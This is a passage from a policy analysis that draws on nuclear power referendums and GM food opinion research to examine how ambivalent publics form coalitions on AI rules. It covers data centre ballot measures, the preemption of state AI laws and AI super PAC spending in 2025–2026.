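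Hensler and Hensler found no strong, well-defined ideology behind opposition to nuclear power, and no strong links to social background. *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative*, a study of Sacramento County, found that conservatives were broadly more likely to oppose the initiative, Proposition 15. Both findings can be right, because a conservative who was as worried about waste as her liberal neighbour could still vote no if she disliked the idea of the state legislature regulating an industry. The Sacramento study also covered only one county, which rejected the measure by 60 percent to 40.

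### Two Swiss votes on one day

Switzerland offers a cleaner test because its citizens voted on a halt and a phase-out on the same day, September 23, 1990. Opponents of nuclear power had launched both proposals after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The first was a ten-year halt on permits for new nuclear installations. The second would forbid new plants and close the existing ones "as soon as possible".

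Voters accepted the halt by 946,077 votes to 789,209 (54.5 percent in favor) and rejected the phase-out by 915,739 to 816,289 (52.9 percent against). These official totals come from the Swiss government's decree, *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 1991). On the same day, 71 percent accepted a constitutional article that let the federal government promote energy saving.

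The halt received 129,788 more yes votes than the phase-out, so at least that many people voted for the halt but not for the phase-out. That number is only about 7.5 percent of those who voted on the halt, but the halt would have failed if they had voted against it.

*Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (Buri and Schloeth, 1991) uses a survey of about 1,000 people, taken after the vote, to find out who the voters were. Of the respondents who had voted, 266 said yes to both proposals, 191 said no to both, and 83 said yes only to the halt. The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed with statements from the campaign.

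| Statement | Yes to both | Yes only to the halt | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can dispose of radioactive waste safely | 88% | 73% | 54% |
| Nuclear power is too dangerous at present, and we need a pause to think | 93% | 64% | 31% |
| Switzerland will still need nuclear power as energy use rises | 14% | 60% | 88% |
| A phase-out would have intolerable economic effects | 12% | 52% | 77% |
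| A phase-out is feasible within 20 to 25 years | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| A ten-year halt would make it harder to keep up with nuclear developments abroad | 22% | 31% | 67% |

Mixed beliefs alone didn't make people vote for the halt. At least a third of those who voted only for the halt must have believed both that nobody can dispose of the waste safely and that the country would still need nuclear power. By the same arithmetic, at least 42 percent of those who voted no to both proposals held the same two beliefs.

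The two groups differed more over the harm they expected from a halt. Two-thirds of those who voted no to both thought a halt would make it harder to keep up with other countries, compared with less than a third of those who voted only for the halt. Buri and Schloeth conclude that this middle group mostly expected to lose nothing by a halt but thought giving up nuclear power for good was too risky. People who worry about a technology they think they need can easily support a pause if they expect it to do no harm.

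The middle group may also have misunderstood the phase-out. Of the respondents who could describe the proposal, 37 percent thought it meant an immediate exit, although its sponsors intended a gradual one by 2030. Buri and Schloeth think that by leaving the date out of the text, the sponsors missed a chance to win over some of the middle group. That seems likely, since 45 percent of the group thought a phase-out was feasible within 25 years.

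The survey's middle group had 83 people, so each percentage for that group could be off by about 11 points in either direction. The group also made up 15 percent of the voters interviewed, about twice the share the official totals imply, partly because 64 percent said they had voted for the halt, more than actually did.

Most Swiss voters don't appear to have wavered between the two sides. Almost half said they had always known how they would vote, and Buri and Schloeth describe the two camps as fairly closed and static. Switzerland was mostly like the imaginary town of Barton, where people disagree with each other. But a small group of Swiss voters with mixed views decided the result. They were more often men, under 40 and on the centre-right, without ties to a party. Many left-wing activists had campaigned for both proposals, but they couldn't have won the halt alone.

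### Sweden's three options

Swedish voters chose among three proposals on nuclear power on March 23, 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The percentages in the table come from *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official report by Statistiska centralbyrån, the national statistics office.

| Option | What it proposed | Votes |
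|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Use at most twelve reactors, then phase them out at a pace that protects jobs and prosperity | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | The same, with more energy saving, public ownership and local safety committees | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Close the six working reactors within ten years and never start the others | 38.7% |
| Blank | No choice | 3.3% |

All three options promised an end to nuclear power, so people who wanted to keep it permanently had nothing to vote for. But Lines 1 and 2, which together won 58 percent of the vote, allowed the number of reactors in service to grow from six to twelve before any had to close. People who voted for them could oppose nuclear power in the long run and still accept it in the meantime.

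Campaigners for Line 2 appealed to this combination. In their leaflet *Därför linje 2* ("Why Line 2"), they promised a phase-out "with reason" that would protect jobs, wages and the environment. They warned that a quick phase-out would threaten jobs, and argued that using the reactors for 20 to 25 years would reduce dependence on oil.

Line 2 beat Line 3 by only 22,433 votes out of 4.8 million, but that margin understates the moderates' lead over the abolitionists. Line 1 had the same basic plan as Line 2, so splitting votes between them carried no real risk of a Line 3 win if politicians counted the two together. The result also doesn't show that nearly everyone wanted a phase-out, because the ballot offered no alternative. It can't show how many Line 1 and Line 2 voters were ambivalent and how many simply liked nuclear power.

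The promised phase-out also depended on people still wanting it later. Holmberg (2023), in *Ännu ett kärnkraftsval*, reports that 54 percent of Swedes favoured long-term use of nuclear power in 2022, up 14 points from 2021, the largest one-year change since the issue became political in the 1970s. A promise to give something up in 25 years appeals to people with mixed feelings partly because it leaves them, or their children, time to change their minds.

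### Reluctant acceptance

British researchers have studied the same mixed feelings with surveys, which let them vary the question. *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!* (Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga, 2008) reports a survey of 1,491 people in autumn 2005, when politicians were beginning to present nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. More people were prepared to accept nuclear power if they believed it would help limit climate change, but very few preferred it to renewable energy when given the choice. Pidgeon and colleagues called this "reluctant acceptance". People saw both climate change and nuclear power as risky, and would put up with nuclear power to avoid something worse.

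In the same survey, only 26 percent supported nuclear power, but 55 percent were willing to accept new nuclear stations if these would help to tackle climate change, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *British public split on nuclear power*. So at least 29 percent would accept new stations on that condition without supporting nuclear power. A pollster would have missed this group by asking only about support, and might have mistaken them for supporters by asking only about climate change.

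Five years later, *Nuclear power, climate change and energy security* (Corner, Venables and colleagues, 2011) reported a survey of 1,822 people. Those who worried more about climate change and energy security were less likely to favour nuclear power. But when the question let people say that they disliked nuclear power and would still accept it under certain conditions, those with more of these worries were more likely to support it.

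A woman who is very worried about climate change and has never trusted nuclear power would say no if asked whether she favours it, and her answer would count as evidence that environmental concern makes people oppose it. With the same feelings, she might say yes if asked whether she would reluctantly accept nuclear power if the alternatives were not enough, because this question, unlike the first, lets her express both her worry and her distrust.

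Some of the reversal could instead come from enthusiasts for nuclear power who don't worry much about the climate and refuse to agree with a statement that begins with dislike. If enough of them did this, supporters of the reluctant statement would look more worried about the climate even if no worried person had become more willing to accept a power station. The reversal is good evidence that the wording matters, but it doesn't show how many people a government could win over.

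Conditional support also weakens when people become less convinced of the reason for it. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of Britons willing to accept new nuclear stations to help limit climate change fell from 56 to 47 percent, although nuclear power had become less unpopular since 2005. The researchers suggest that growing doubt about climate change may partly explain the fall. Corner and colleagues concluded that worries about climate and energy would increase acceptance only once people thought their preferred options had run out.

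### What carries over to AI

The nuclear votes suggest that people with mixed feelings are much more willing to restrict something that doesn't exist yet than to give up something they already have. A law that took away today's chatbots would resemble Proposition 15, while a temporary halt on training more powerful systems would be closer to the Swiss halt, because people could keep using existing systems. Campaigners who want a halt would probably do better to say so explicitly and give a date or condition for its end, since many Swiss voters assumed the worst when the text had no date.

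The Swiss result doesn't mean a halt on AI would pass, though. Swiss voters could choose a halt, a phase-out or neither, but weren't offered tougher safety standards at working plants. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, most of the support for a ban on more powerful AI disappeared once mandatory standards were an option. The drawbacks of a halt also seem much larger to Americans who worry about China than they did to the Swiss voters who supported theirs. Opponents of an AI halt would want to convince people with mixed feelings that other countries would pull ahead, as most Swiss voters who rejected both proposals believed about nuclear power.

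People may also want different things from a pause. Among Swiss voters who supported the halt, 23 percent said it would give the country ten years to look for alternative energy, and 22 percent said it would encourage such research. Only 7 percent mentioned time to make the plants safer. Advocates of a halt on AI rely mainly on this last reason, since they mostly want time to make the technology safer and no alternative could replace AI as solar power could replace nuclear plants.

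A rule that companies must prove an AI system safe before releasing it sounds moderate, and an ambivalent public may well support it. But if nobody can say what would count as proof, the rule could work as a ban, as California's waste condition did for new nuclear plants. That would please people who wanted a ban all along, but those who supported the rule to get safe AI might feel cheated. A test that companies can pass, set by a named agency with a deadline for deciding, would avoid much of this problem. The rule would also have to survive in court. If Congress reserved AI safety for the federal government, the 1983 ruling suggests that states could still defend some laws as economic policy, but only where Congress had left them that power.

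Pollsters could borrow the British method more directly by asking people whether they agree with a statement such as "I would accept AI in hospital diagnosis, even though I don't like it, if independent testers have approved it". Asking separately about dislike, acceptance and the condition would show which safeguard changes minds. It would also avoid the problem of enthusiasts rejecting the statement because it says they dislike AI.

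The comparison calls for care because nuclear plants are few and local. Officials can count them, and voters can find out whether one is planned nearby. When Switzerland voted, only a handful of projects were still under discussion, and Menzi (2010), in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*, notes that the most controversial one, at Kaiseraugst, had already been abandoned. By contrast, companies can release an AI system in every town at once and move its training to another country. Data centres are the part of AI most like nuclear plants.

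Accidents also changed opinion on nuclear power in ways that earlier polls could not predict. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, 17 percent of Japanese people were willing to accept new plants to tackle climate change, down from 33 percent in 2007. British opinion hardly changed. In Switzerland, 61 percent called the risks of nuclear power intolerable just after Chernobyl and 54 percent did four years later, but only 2 percent of those who voted for the halt gave Chernobyl as a reason. A serious AI accident could shift opinion as sharply as Fukushima did in Japan, but the size and length of the shift may depend on where the accident happens and whether voters think their own country's systems are safer.

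The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is probably that few people used nuclear power directly. Their electricity was the same whether it came from a reactor or a dam, so a voter who supported a halt gave up nothing she could see. Someone who uses AI every day would notice if a law took it away or made it worse. She might resist a ban more strongly than the Swiss did, but she might also want more say over how AI works. Swiss voters later faced similar choices over genetic engineering, which could affect them as patients and shoppers.

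## Genetic engineering: accepted in medicine, restricted in food

Genetic engineering means changing the DNA of a plant, animal or microbe in a way that doesn't happen through natural mating. Drug companies use it to make medicines such as insulin, and seed companies use it to make genetically modified (GM) crops, such as maize that resists insects. Since the 1990s Europeans have mostly accepted it in medicine but resisted it in food. Swiss voters rejected a ban on a wide range of genetic engineering in 1998 but voted to halt GM farming in 2005.

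### Mixed feelings about GM food

Poortinga and Pidgeon, two of the researchers who studied Britain's "reluctant acceptance" of nuclear power, also studied GM food. In *Exploring the structure of attitudes toward genetically modified food* (2006), they found they could treat people's views of its risks and benefits as independent, so someone who thought it risky might or might not also think it useful. They sorted Britons into positive, negative, indifferent and ambivalent groups, which differed in how favourable they were overall, how involved they felt in the issue and how sure they were of their opinions. Asking people how much the issue matters to them should therefore help to tell the indifferent from the ambivalent.

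In 2003, the polling company MORI interviewed 1,363 people in their homes for Pidgeon's team at the University of East Anglia. According to Ipsos MORI's *GM Food*, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent, the largest group, did neither. Eighty-five percent thought that we don't know enough about its long-term effects on health, but 44 percent saw possible benefits for the environment, 45 percent for consumers and 56 percent for developing countries. At least 41 percent must therefore have seen possible benefits for developing countries while also thinking that we don't know enough about the long-term health effects.

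Some people in the middle were torn and others didn't care. Fifty-six percent agreed that they had mixed feelings about GM food, and 32 percent agreed that they were "not that bothered" about it. Twenty-seven percent called it acceptable, twice as many as supported it. Similarly, more Britons would accept new nuclear stations than support nuclear power.

Few of the people MORI surveyed expected to gain much from GM food themselves. They rated its benefits to them personally from 0 (none) to 6 (very high), with 3 meaning "some benefits". Thirty-four percent answered 0, and only 9 percent gave a rating above 3.

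### The missing benefit

Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argued in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that most opponents of GM food objected because they saw no need for it. Experts had often assumed that people opposed it because they exaggerated its risks, and recommended explaining the risks better. In group discussions in ten European countries, people asked why anyone would modify food when the shops were already full. They generally spoke well of medical uses, which could relieve pain and cure illness.

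Gaskell and colleagues then used the 1999 Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. They grouped respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed risks to future generations.

| Group | Sees benefits | Sees risks | Share | Would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
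| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

The trade-off group comes closest to being ambivalent, although its members may not feel strongly about either of the two statements they agreed with. They split almost evenly, as you would expect of people weighing a benefit against a risk. They differed from the relaxed group mainly in trust. Each extra point on a scale of trust in government, industry and shops raised the odds of being relaxed by about 50 percent.

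By a rough calculation from the table, a visible benefit would have raised support for GM food far more than reassurance about its risks. About 33 percent of the whole sample wanted to encourage GM food. If the sceptical group had stopped seeing risks but still saw no benefit, and had then answered like the uninterested group, support would have risen by only about 6 points. If the sceptics had come to see a benefit but still saw the risk, and had answered like the trade-off group, support would have risen by about 22 points, to a majority.

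The calculation assumes that beliefs about benefits cause support. But someone may deny that GM food has any benefits because she already dislikes it, and then a cheaper or healthier tomato wouldn't change her mind. Gaskell and colleagues discuss research in which feelings shape beliefs in this way, and their survey can't rule it out.

The researchers also suggest that sceptics use a shortcut that decision theorists call lexicographic, judging a product by its most important feature and ignoring the rest. If a product seems pointless to them, they give its risks little weight. The evidence for this is weaker. Among people who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits, those who saw the most risk scored about 0.7 points lower on support than those who saw the least. Among people who saw no benefit, the gap was about 0.3 points. But allowing for this difference raised the share of variation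 the researchers could explain by only 0.3 percentage points, from 27.0 to 27.3 percent.

The table also leaves out everyone who gave a neutral answer or didn't know, leaving 4,524 people. The share of people who were indifferent or uncertain was probably much higher than 6 percent.

Rowe and Watermeyer's *A review of research on public attitudes to Genetically Modified foods* describes a 2005 analysis of 25 studies of what people would pay for GM and non-GM food. On average, people valued non-GM food 23 to 42 percent more highly, depending on how the analysts averaged the results. A direct benefit to the consumer, such as better nutrition, cut that gap by about half. The first GM crops on the market had mainly benefited farmers.

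In the MORI survey, 59 percent of people were concerned about genetic testing for inherited diseases, and 51 percent were concerned about GM food. But 59 percent also called genetic testing a good thing, compared with only 14 percent for GM food. Testing reads genes without changing them, so this isn't a direct comparison of two kinds of genetic engineering, but it does suggest that people will accept a good deal of worry for the sake of their health.

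### The people who filled in the forms

Before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially, the British government sponsored a national debate in 2002 and 2003 called GM Nation?, run by an independent board. Organisers held meetings around the country and received 36,557 responses on paper and online, according to Pidgeon's *Perceptions and Public Policy* (2004). Fifty-four percent of respondents never wanted GM crops in Britain, according to *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003), by the campaign group GMWatch. Another 18 percent would accept them only if they didn't contaminate other crops, and 13 percent wanted more research first. So even among people motivated enough to respond, nearly a third set conditions rather than rejecting GM crops outright.

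The board thought the wider public was more cautious than hostile. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?*, the board concluded that people wanted no GM crops without further trials, firm regulation and proven benefits to society. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes how independent evaluators, including Pidgeon, agreed that the debate had exaggerated outright opposition. They had commissioned the MORI survey partly to check this. The gap between 36 and 54 percent is only a rough measure of the exaggeration, because opposing GM food is not quite the same as never wanting GM crops.

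The board also found that people's attitudes hardened as they learned more about GM. That may be true of those who took part, but in MORI's surveys of the general public, strong opposition fell from 30 percent in February 2003 to 17 percent in late summer, while the share who neither supported nor opposed GM food rose from 25 to 39 percent. The late-summer interviewers asked several other questions about GM food before asking whether people supported it, which may have reminded people of arguments on both sides.

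GMWatch's *Public opposition to GM crops has hardened during the past two years* (2004) reports that in 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize for commercial growing and refused two other crops. This case-by-case approach suited the cautious public better than it suited the people who had answered "never". It probably did little to build trust, since 79 percent of MORI's respondents wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food and only 19 percent were confident that the government was regulating it adequately.

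### Europe's halt and the label

Rowe and Watermeyer recount that British supermarkets began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes in 1996, and that it sold well. In the same year, unlabelled American GM soya entered European food during the crisis over BSE, a cattle disease that people can catch from beef. Newspapers wrote of "Frankenfoods", and by 1999 Europe had stopped approving new GM crops.

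The EU replaced its halt on approvals with stricter rules. A 2001 directive tightened the monitoring of approved crops and made risk assessments more open. Laws passed in 2003 required companies to label food with GM ingredients and keep records of them along the supply chain, and approvals resumed in 2004. The labelling rules allow accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent if the EU has authorised the GM crop, according to the Food Standards Agency's *GM Labelling* (2013). By 2017 the EU had licensed about 60 GM crops for import but only one for European farmers to grow, and many member states had opted out of growing it.

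Labels suited people with mixed feelings because they left the choice to each shopper. A woman who thinks GM maize might help African farmers but doesn't want to feed it to her children can support a labelling law and not buy the maize. In an American poll described in PRovoke Media's *Americans see risks and benefits from GM foods*, 71 percent expected GM crops to increase agricultural production, 54 percent expected them to upset the balance of nature, and 84 percent wanted compulsory labels. These figures imply that at least 55 percent both expected higher production and wanted labels.

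Few shoppers use GM labels. Researchers interviewed 1,467 people in 2012 for the Food Standards Agency, the British food regulator. Only 2 percent mentioned GM when asked what they looked for on a label, but about two-thirds called GM labels important when the interviewer raised the subject. In separate group discussions, most people still wanted labelling after hearing that it might raise costs, and thought consumers shouldn't pay for it.

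Critics argued that labels entrenched opposition to GM food. Shoppers may read "contains GM" as a warning, and shops may then drop the ingredient to avoid the label, so nobody gets used to eating it. The agency's survey partly supports this. Forty-nine percent of respondents said they would be less likely to buy a new product with such a label. According to the agency's report, people associate labels with health, safety and quality, so even discussing a GM label can put GM in a negative light.

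But campaigners were already saying in September 2003, before the new laws applied, that supermarkets saw no market for GM food, so labels can't be why shops first rejected it. Opinion didn't harden afterwards either, as British support for GM food rose from 10 percent in 1999 to 19 percent in 2008, according to Public Sector Catering's *FSA publishes research on attitudes to new food technologies* (2010). Labels may still have slowed this rise by keeping GM ingredients out of shops.

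### Two Swiss votes, seven years apart

On June 7, 1998, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban GM animals, the release of GM organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Medical researchers use GM mice to study human diseases, so the ban would have reached well beyond food. Only 33.3 percent voted for it, according to Hardmeier and Scheiwiller's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998* (1998), and no canton approved it. The Social Democrats and the Greens backed it, while the three main parties of the centre and right opposed it (Année Politique Suisse, *Abstimmungsparolen 1998*).

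The proposal of November 27, 2005 was much narrower. It would bar farmers from growing GM plants or keeping GM animals for five years. The government and parliament opposed it, arguing that existing law already protected people, animals and the environment, according to the official voter booklet, *Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (Bundesrat, 2005). It passed by 1,125,835 votes to 896,482 (55.7 percent) and won every canton (official decree, Bundesrat, 2006). In *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*, Menzi (2010) calls the moratorium a "pause for thought", the term she also used for the nuclear halt of 1990.

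The 2005 proposal had a time limit and did not cover medicine, which probably made it easier for people with mixed feelings to support. Shoppers gave up very little, because the halt applied to Swiss farms and not to the food they already bought. But the proposal also had better allies, since the Swiss farmers' union launched it together with environmental and consumer groups and the Greens. Fourteen cantonal branches of two centre-right parties then defied their national leaders to support it. Hirter (2005) attributes this mainly to politicians who represented farmers.

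These votes are weaker evidence than the two nuclear votes, which took place on the same day. The genetic engineering votes were seven years apart, so the rise of 22 points could also reflect changes in opinion or in who turned out. The halt has lasted far longer than voters agreed to in 2005, because parliament has extended it several times. Opponents of a temporary halt on AI could fairly cite this as an example of how a pause becomes permanent, while supporters could answer that elected politicians had to renew it each time.

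### AI as a phone or as soya

Gaskell and colleagues compare GM food with mobile phones. Many people worried that phones might damage the brain, especially in children, but more and more people bought them because they were useful. Most people probably see AI chatbots the same way. In the University of Wisconsin's 2025 survey, 75 percent of Americans rated AI at least somewhat beneficial, whereas only about a third of the Europeans in Gaskell and colleagues' table saw benefits in GM food. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that few people would reject AI for the most common reason people rejected GM food, which was that they saw no benefit in it.

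If so, information about risk may matter more for AI than it did for GM food. Telling sceptical shoppers that GM soya was safe didn't give them a reason to want it. People who find AI useful but worry about it already have a reason to want it, so convincing evidence that a system is safe or unsafe could change whether they support it.

Gaskell and colleagues point out that using a mobile phone is voluntary, unlike eating unlabelled food. The software that employers use to sort job applications seems more like unlabelled food, because the employer saves time while the applicant bears the risk of an unfair rejection.

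Labels help only people who have an alternative. A reader who sees that a chatbot wrote an article can read another one, but an applicant who learns that every large employer uses the same software gains little. Labels also don't prevent harm to people other than the buyer. A shopper could use a label to avoid GM maize, but an organic farmer couldn't use one to keep the maize's pollen out of her field. Similarly, a label on an AI product wouldn't protect people from a cyberattack that a criminal planned with it.

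The Swiss compromise would be harder to apply to AI. A law can halt GM crops and leave medical laboratories alone because farms and laboratories are separate places. Companies train general AI systems once and sell them for drug research, customer service and much else, so a halt on training would affect all these uses. Since Americans are most hopeful about AI in medical research, opponents of a halt could argue that it would harm patients, as opponents of the proposed Swiss ban did in 1998. Supporters could exempt specialised medical systems, but not the general ones that doctors and researchers also use.

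## Which coalitions formed and which failed, 2025 to 2026

A majority of Americans could support AI rules and a majority could also oppose an AI ban, without anyone changing their mind. In October 2026, 40 percent told Navigator Research that they were more anxious than hopeful about AI, 27 percent were more hopeful, and 26 percent were equally hopeful and anxious. If the whole mixed group sided with the anxious group in favor of rules and with the hopeful group against a ban, 66 percent would support rules and 53 percent would oppose a ban.

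This is only an illustration, because none of the three groups would vote as a block. A slightly better version lets the mixed group split. If s is the share of it that sides with the anxious, then

support = 40 + 26s

opposition = 27 + 26(1 − s)

and support is larger whenever s is above one quarter. So if every anxious person backed a measure and every hopeful person opposed it, the opponents would need more than three-quarters of the people with mixed feelings to win.

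Many people who are hopeful about AI want rules. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43 percent of people who expected AI's impact to be very positive thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Among people who expected equal good and harm, 57 percent thought so. Overall, 65 percent of the sample said "too little". People who expected equal good and harm made up 32 percent of the sample and supplied about 18 of those 65 points. Everyone else supplied about 47, which is less than a majority of the sample. Many anxious people don't want a ban. Only 21 percent of likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute chose one when mandatory standards were also an option.

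By this reasoning, rules should attract broader coalitions than bans. Events in 2025 and 2026 only partly fit that prediction. Local voters passed twenty bans and halts on data centres, while Congress passed no broad law on AI safety.

### Data centres: a coalition of neighbours

On November 3, 2026, voters opposed data centre development in 40 of 41 local contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the contests for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections.

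| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres completely | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some, such as the largest | 12 | Passed |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Require voter approval for large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Add zoning rules or financial guarantees | 3 | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Defeated |
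| Rezone or open land for data centres, or uphold terms for talks with a developer | 6 | Defeated |
| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

Voters backed strict measures as readily as mild ones. Opponents of development lost only in Harwood, where the proposed limit was one of the mildest on any ballot. Of the 40 results, 31 are legally binding. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local contests held earlier in the year.

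The score of 40 to 1 counts towns, so it overstates how far voters agreed. In Annenberg's survey, 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. If the neutral people had stayed at home, opponents would have won 70 percent of the vote, and if they had split evenly, 64 percent. With margins like these, opponents would win almost everywhere. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) puts the actual share for restriction at 77 percent of 265,967 votes. That figure is approximate, because the article comes from an advocacy outlet and counts 47 measures where Ballotpedia counts 41.

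The votes may have been more lopsided than the poll for two reasons. Towns tend to vote on data centres where a company has proposed one or a campaign has started, so the 41 contests are not a representative sample of the country. Opinion had also moved against data centres. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports Navigator's finding that the share of people opposed to a data centre in their community rose from 32 percent in December 2025 to 58 percent by September 2026, while the share strongly opposed rose from 17 to 36 percent.

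The people who joined these campaigns had little else in common. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, and a bipartisan group there, Conserve Ohio, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. In Texas, an organiser told Ruddock that rural people linked the state's tax breaks for data centres to the closure of their schools. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes the results as part of Black environmental organisers' long fight over pollution and utility bills.

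Opponents objected mostly to the data centres themselves. In Navigator's survey, 44 percent of Americans chose higher energy use and utility costs as a concern, 38 percent chose scarce water, and 24 percent chose secrecy and residents' lack of a say. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also found that the campaigns centred on electricity costs and local control. People can have these concerns without having a view on whether AI is good for the world. Fifty-five percent of Navigator's respondents used AI at least weekly, so at least 13 percent used it that often and still opposed a data centre nearby.

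The best explanation of the result is therefore that the costs were local. Partisanship explains little, since 63 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans opposed a local data centre. Heavy spending in Ohio by Build American AI, an affiliate of the industry's largest campaign network, didn't prevent the result. People with mixed feelings about AI could vote against a data centre and still use chatbots, so their ambivalence didn't hinder the opponents.

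Supporters of development can reasonably reply that data centres bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue, as Trapnell (2026) acknowledges in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, and that the services that run on them benefit people far away. If every town refuses them, everyone may lose those benefits, even though one town's refusal would make little difference. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, the Democratic campaign adviser, said at Newsweek's webinar that some places want the economic development and that he opposed a nationwide ban on data centres.

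Local votes avoid this problem because a town that wants a data centre can have one. A statewide halt would not, and several states may now try it. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause on construction. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) said that Democratic victories in governors' races would probably slow building. The idea seems popular so far. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. But some of them may have been picturing a data centre near their own homes, and a statewide ban would also stop those that people elsewhere in the state want for the jobs.

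### Preemption: agreeing on what to stop

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a preemption provision from a budget bill. The provision, which the House of Representatives had passed, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years.

Fewer senators disliked the idea than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the provision, voted to remove it once it was clear the provision would fail. But the coalition against it was already broad. Democrats wanted to keep state protections for consumers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to keep state laws that protect children online and stop companies from copying musicians' voices. Many Republican governors objected to Washington taking power from their states.

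These people would have had great trouble writing an AI law together, but to oppose preemption they only had to agree that states should keep the laws they had. A voter with mixed feelings could likewise oppose preemption without deciding how strict the rules should be, because a vote against it left that question to her state.

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling one product nationwide can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules, and that small companies would be hurt most because they can't afford the lawyers. J. D. Vance, now vice-president, warned as a senator that premature regulation could protect established companies from competition. According to *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, from the free-market R Street Institute, the race with China had become the dominant concern about AI in Congress, and many supporters of preemption think conflicting state laws would slow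 the US down. Many Americans are open to part of this argument. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, 52 percent chose the federal government.

Supporters had trouble because Congress hadn't written any federal rules to replace the state ones. Someone who wants the federal government to take the lead can still object to losing her state's law without getting a federal one.

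President Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to prepare a national law. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order helped industry lobbyists at the expense of the consumers and advocates who had spent years on state rules, and that it made the divide between the parties clearer. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* points out that no national law followed, and that voters cared more and more about AI but had no bill to focus their concern on.

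The order didn't unite the Republican Party. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill that would require AI companies to be more open about their systems. He criticised AI super PACs (campaign committees that can spend unlimited amounts) while running for the state senate, and he won in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). One race in one state proves little, but it shows that a Republican could defy the president on state AI laws without losing his own party's voters.

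In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their 269-page draft bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In theory, this should appeal to people with mixed feelings about AI, since it gives companies one set of rules and the public regular inspections.

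The draft federal bill drew opposition from several sides within days. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats came out against it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Distrust among the organised groups is a more likely explanation than ambivalence among voters, because few voters can have heard of the draft. The groups already have state laws, while the value of the promised federal audits would depend on who carried them out. Party politics also mattered, since House Democrats had reason to wait for an election they expected to win.

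By late November 2026 the campaign group EPIC had contested every federal attempt since the December order to preempt state AI laws. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). States still have their own AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave this patchwork in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. If they offer strong federal rules in exchange for limits on the states, the coalition of July 2025 may split, because some members wanted strict rules, whether state or federal, and others wanted Washington to stay out.

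### Campaign money: two networks that avoided the subject

The AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the money came from two networks.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on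 elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

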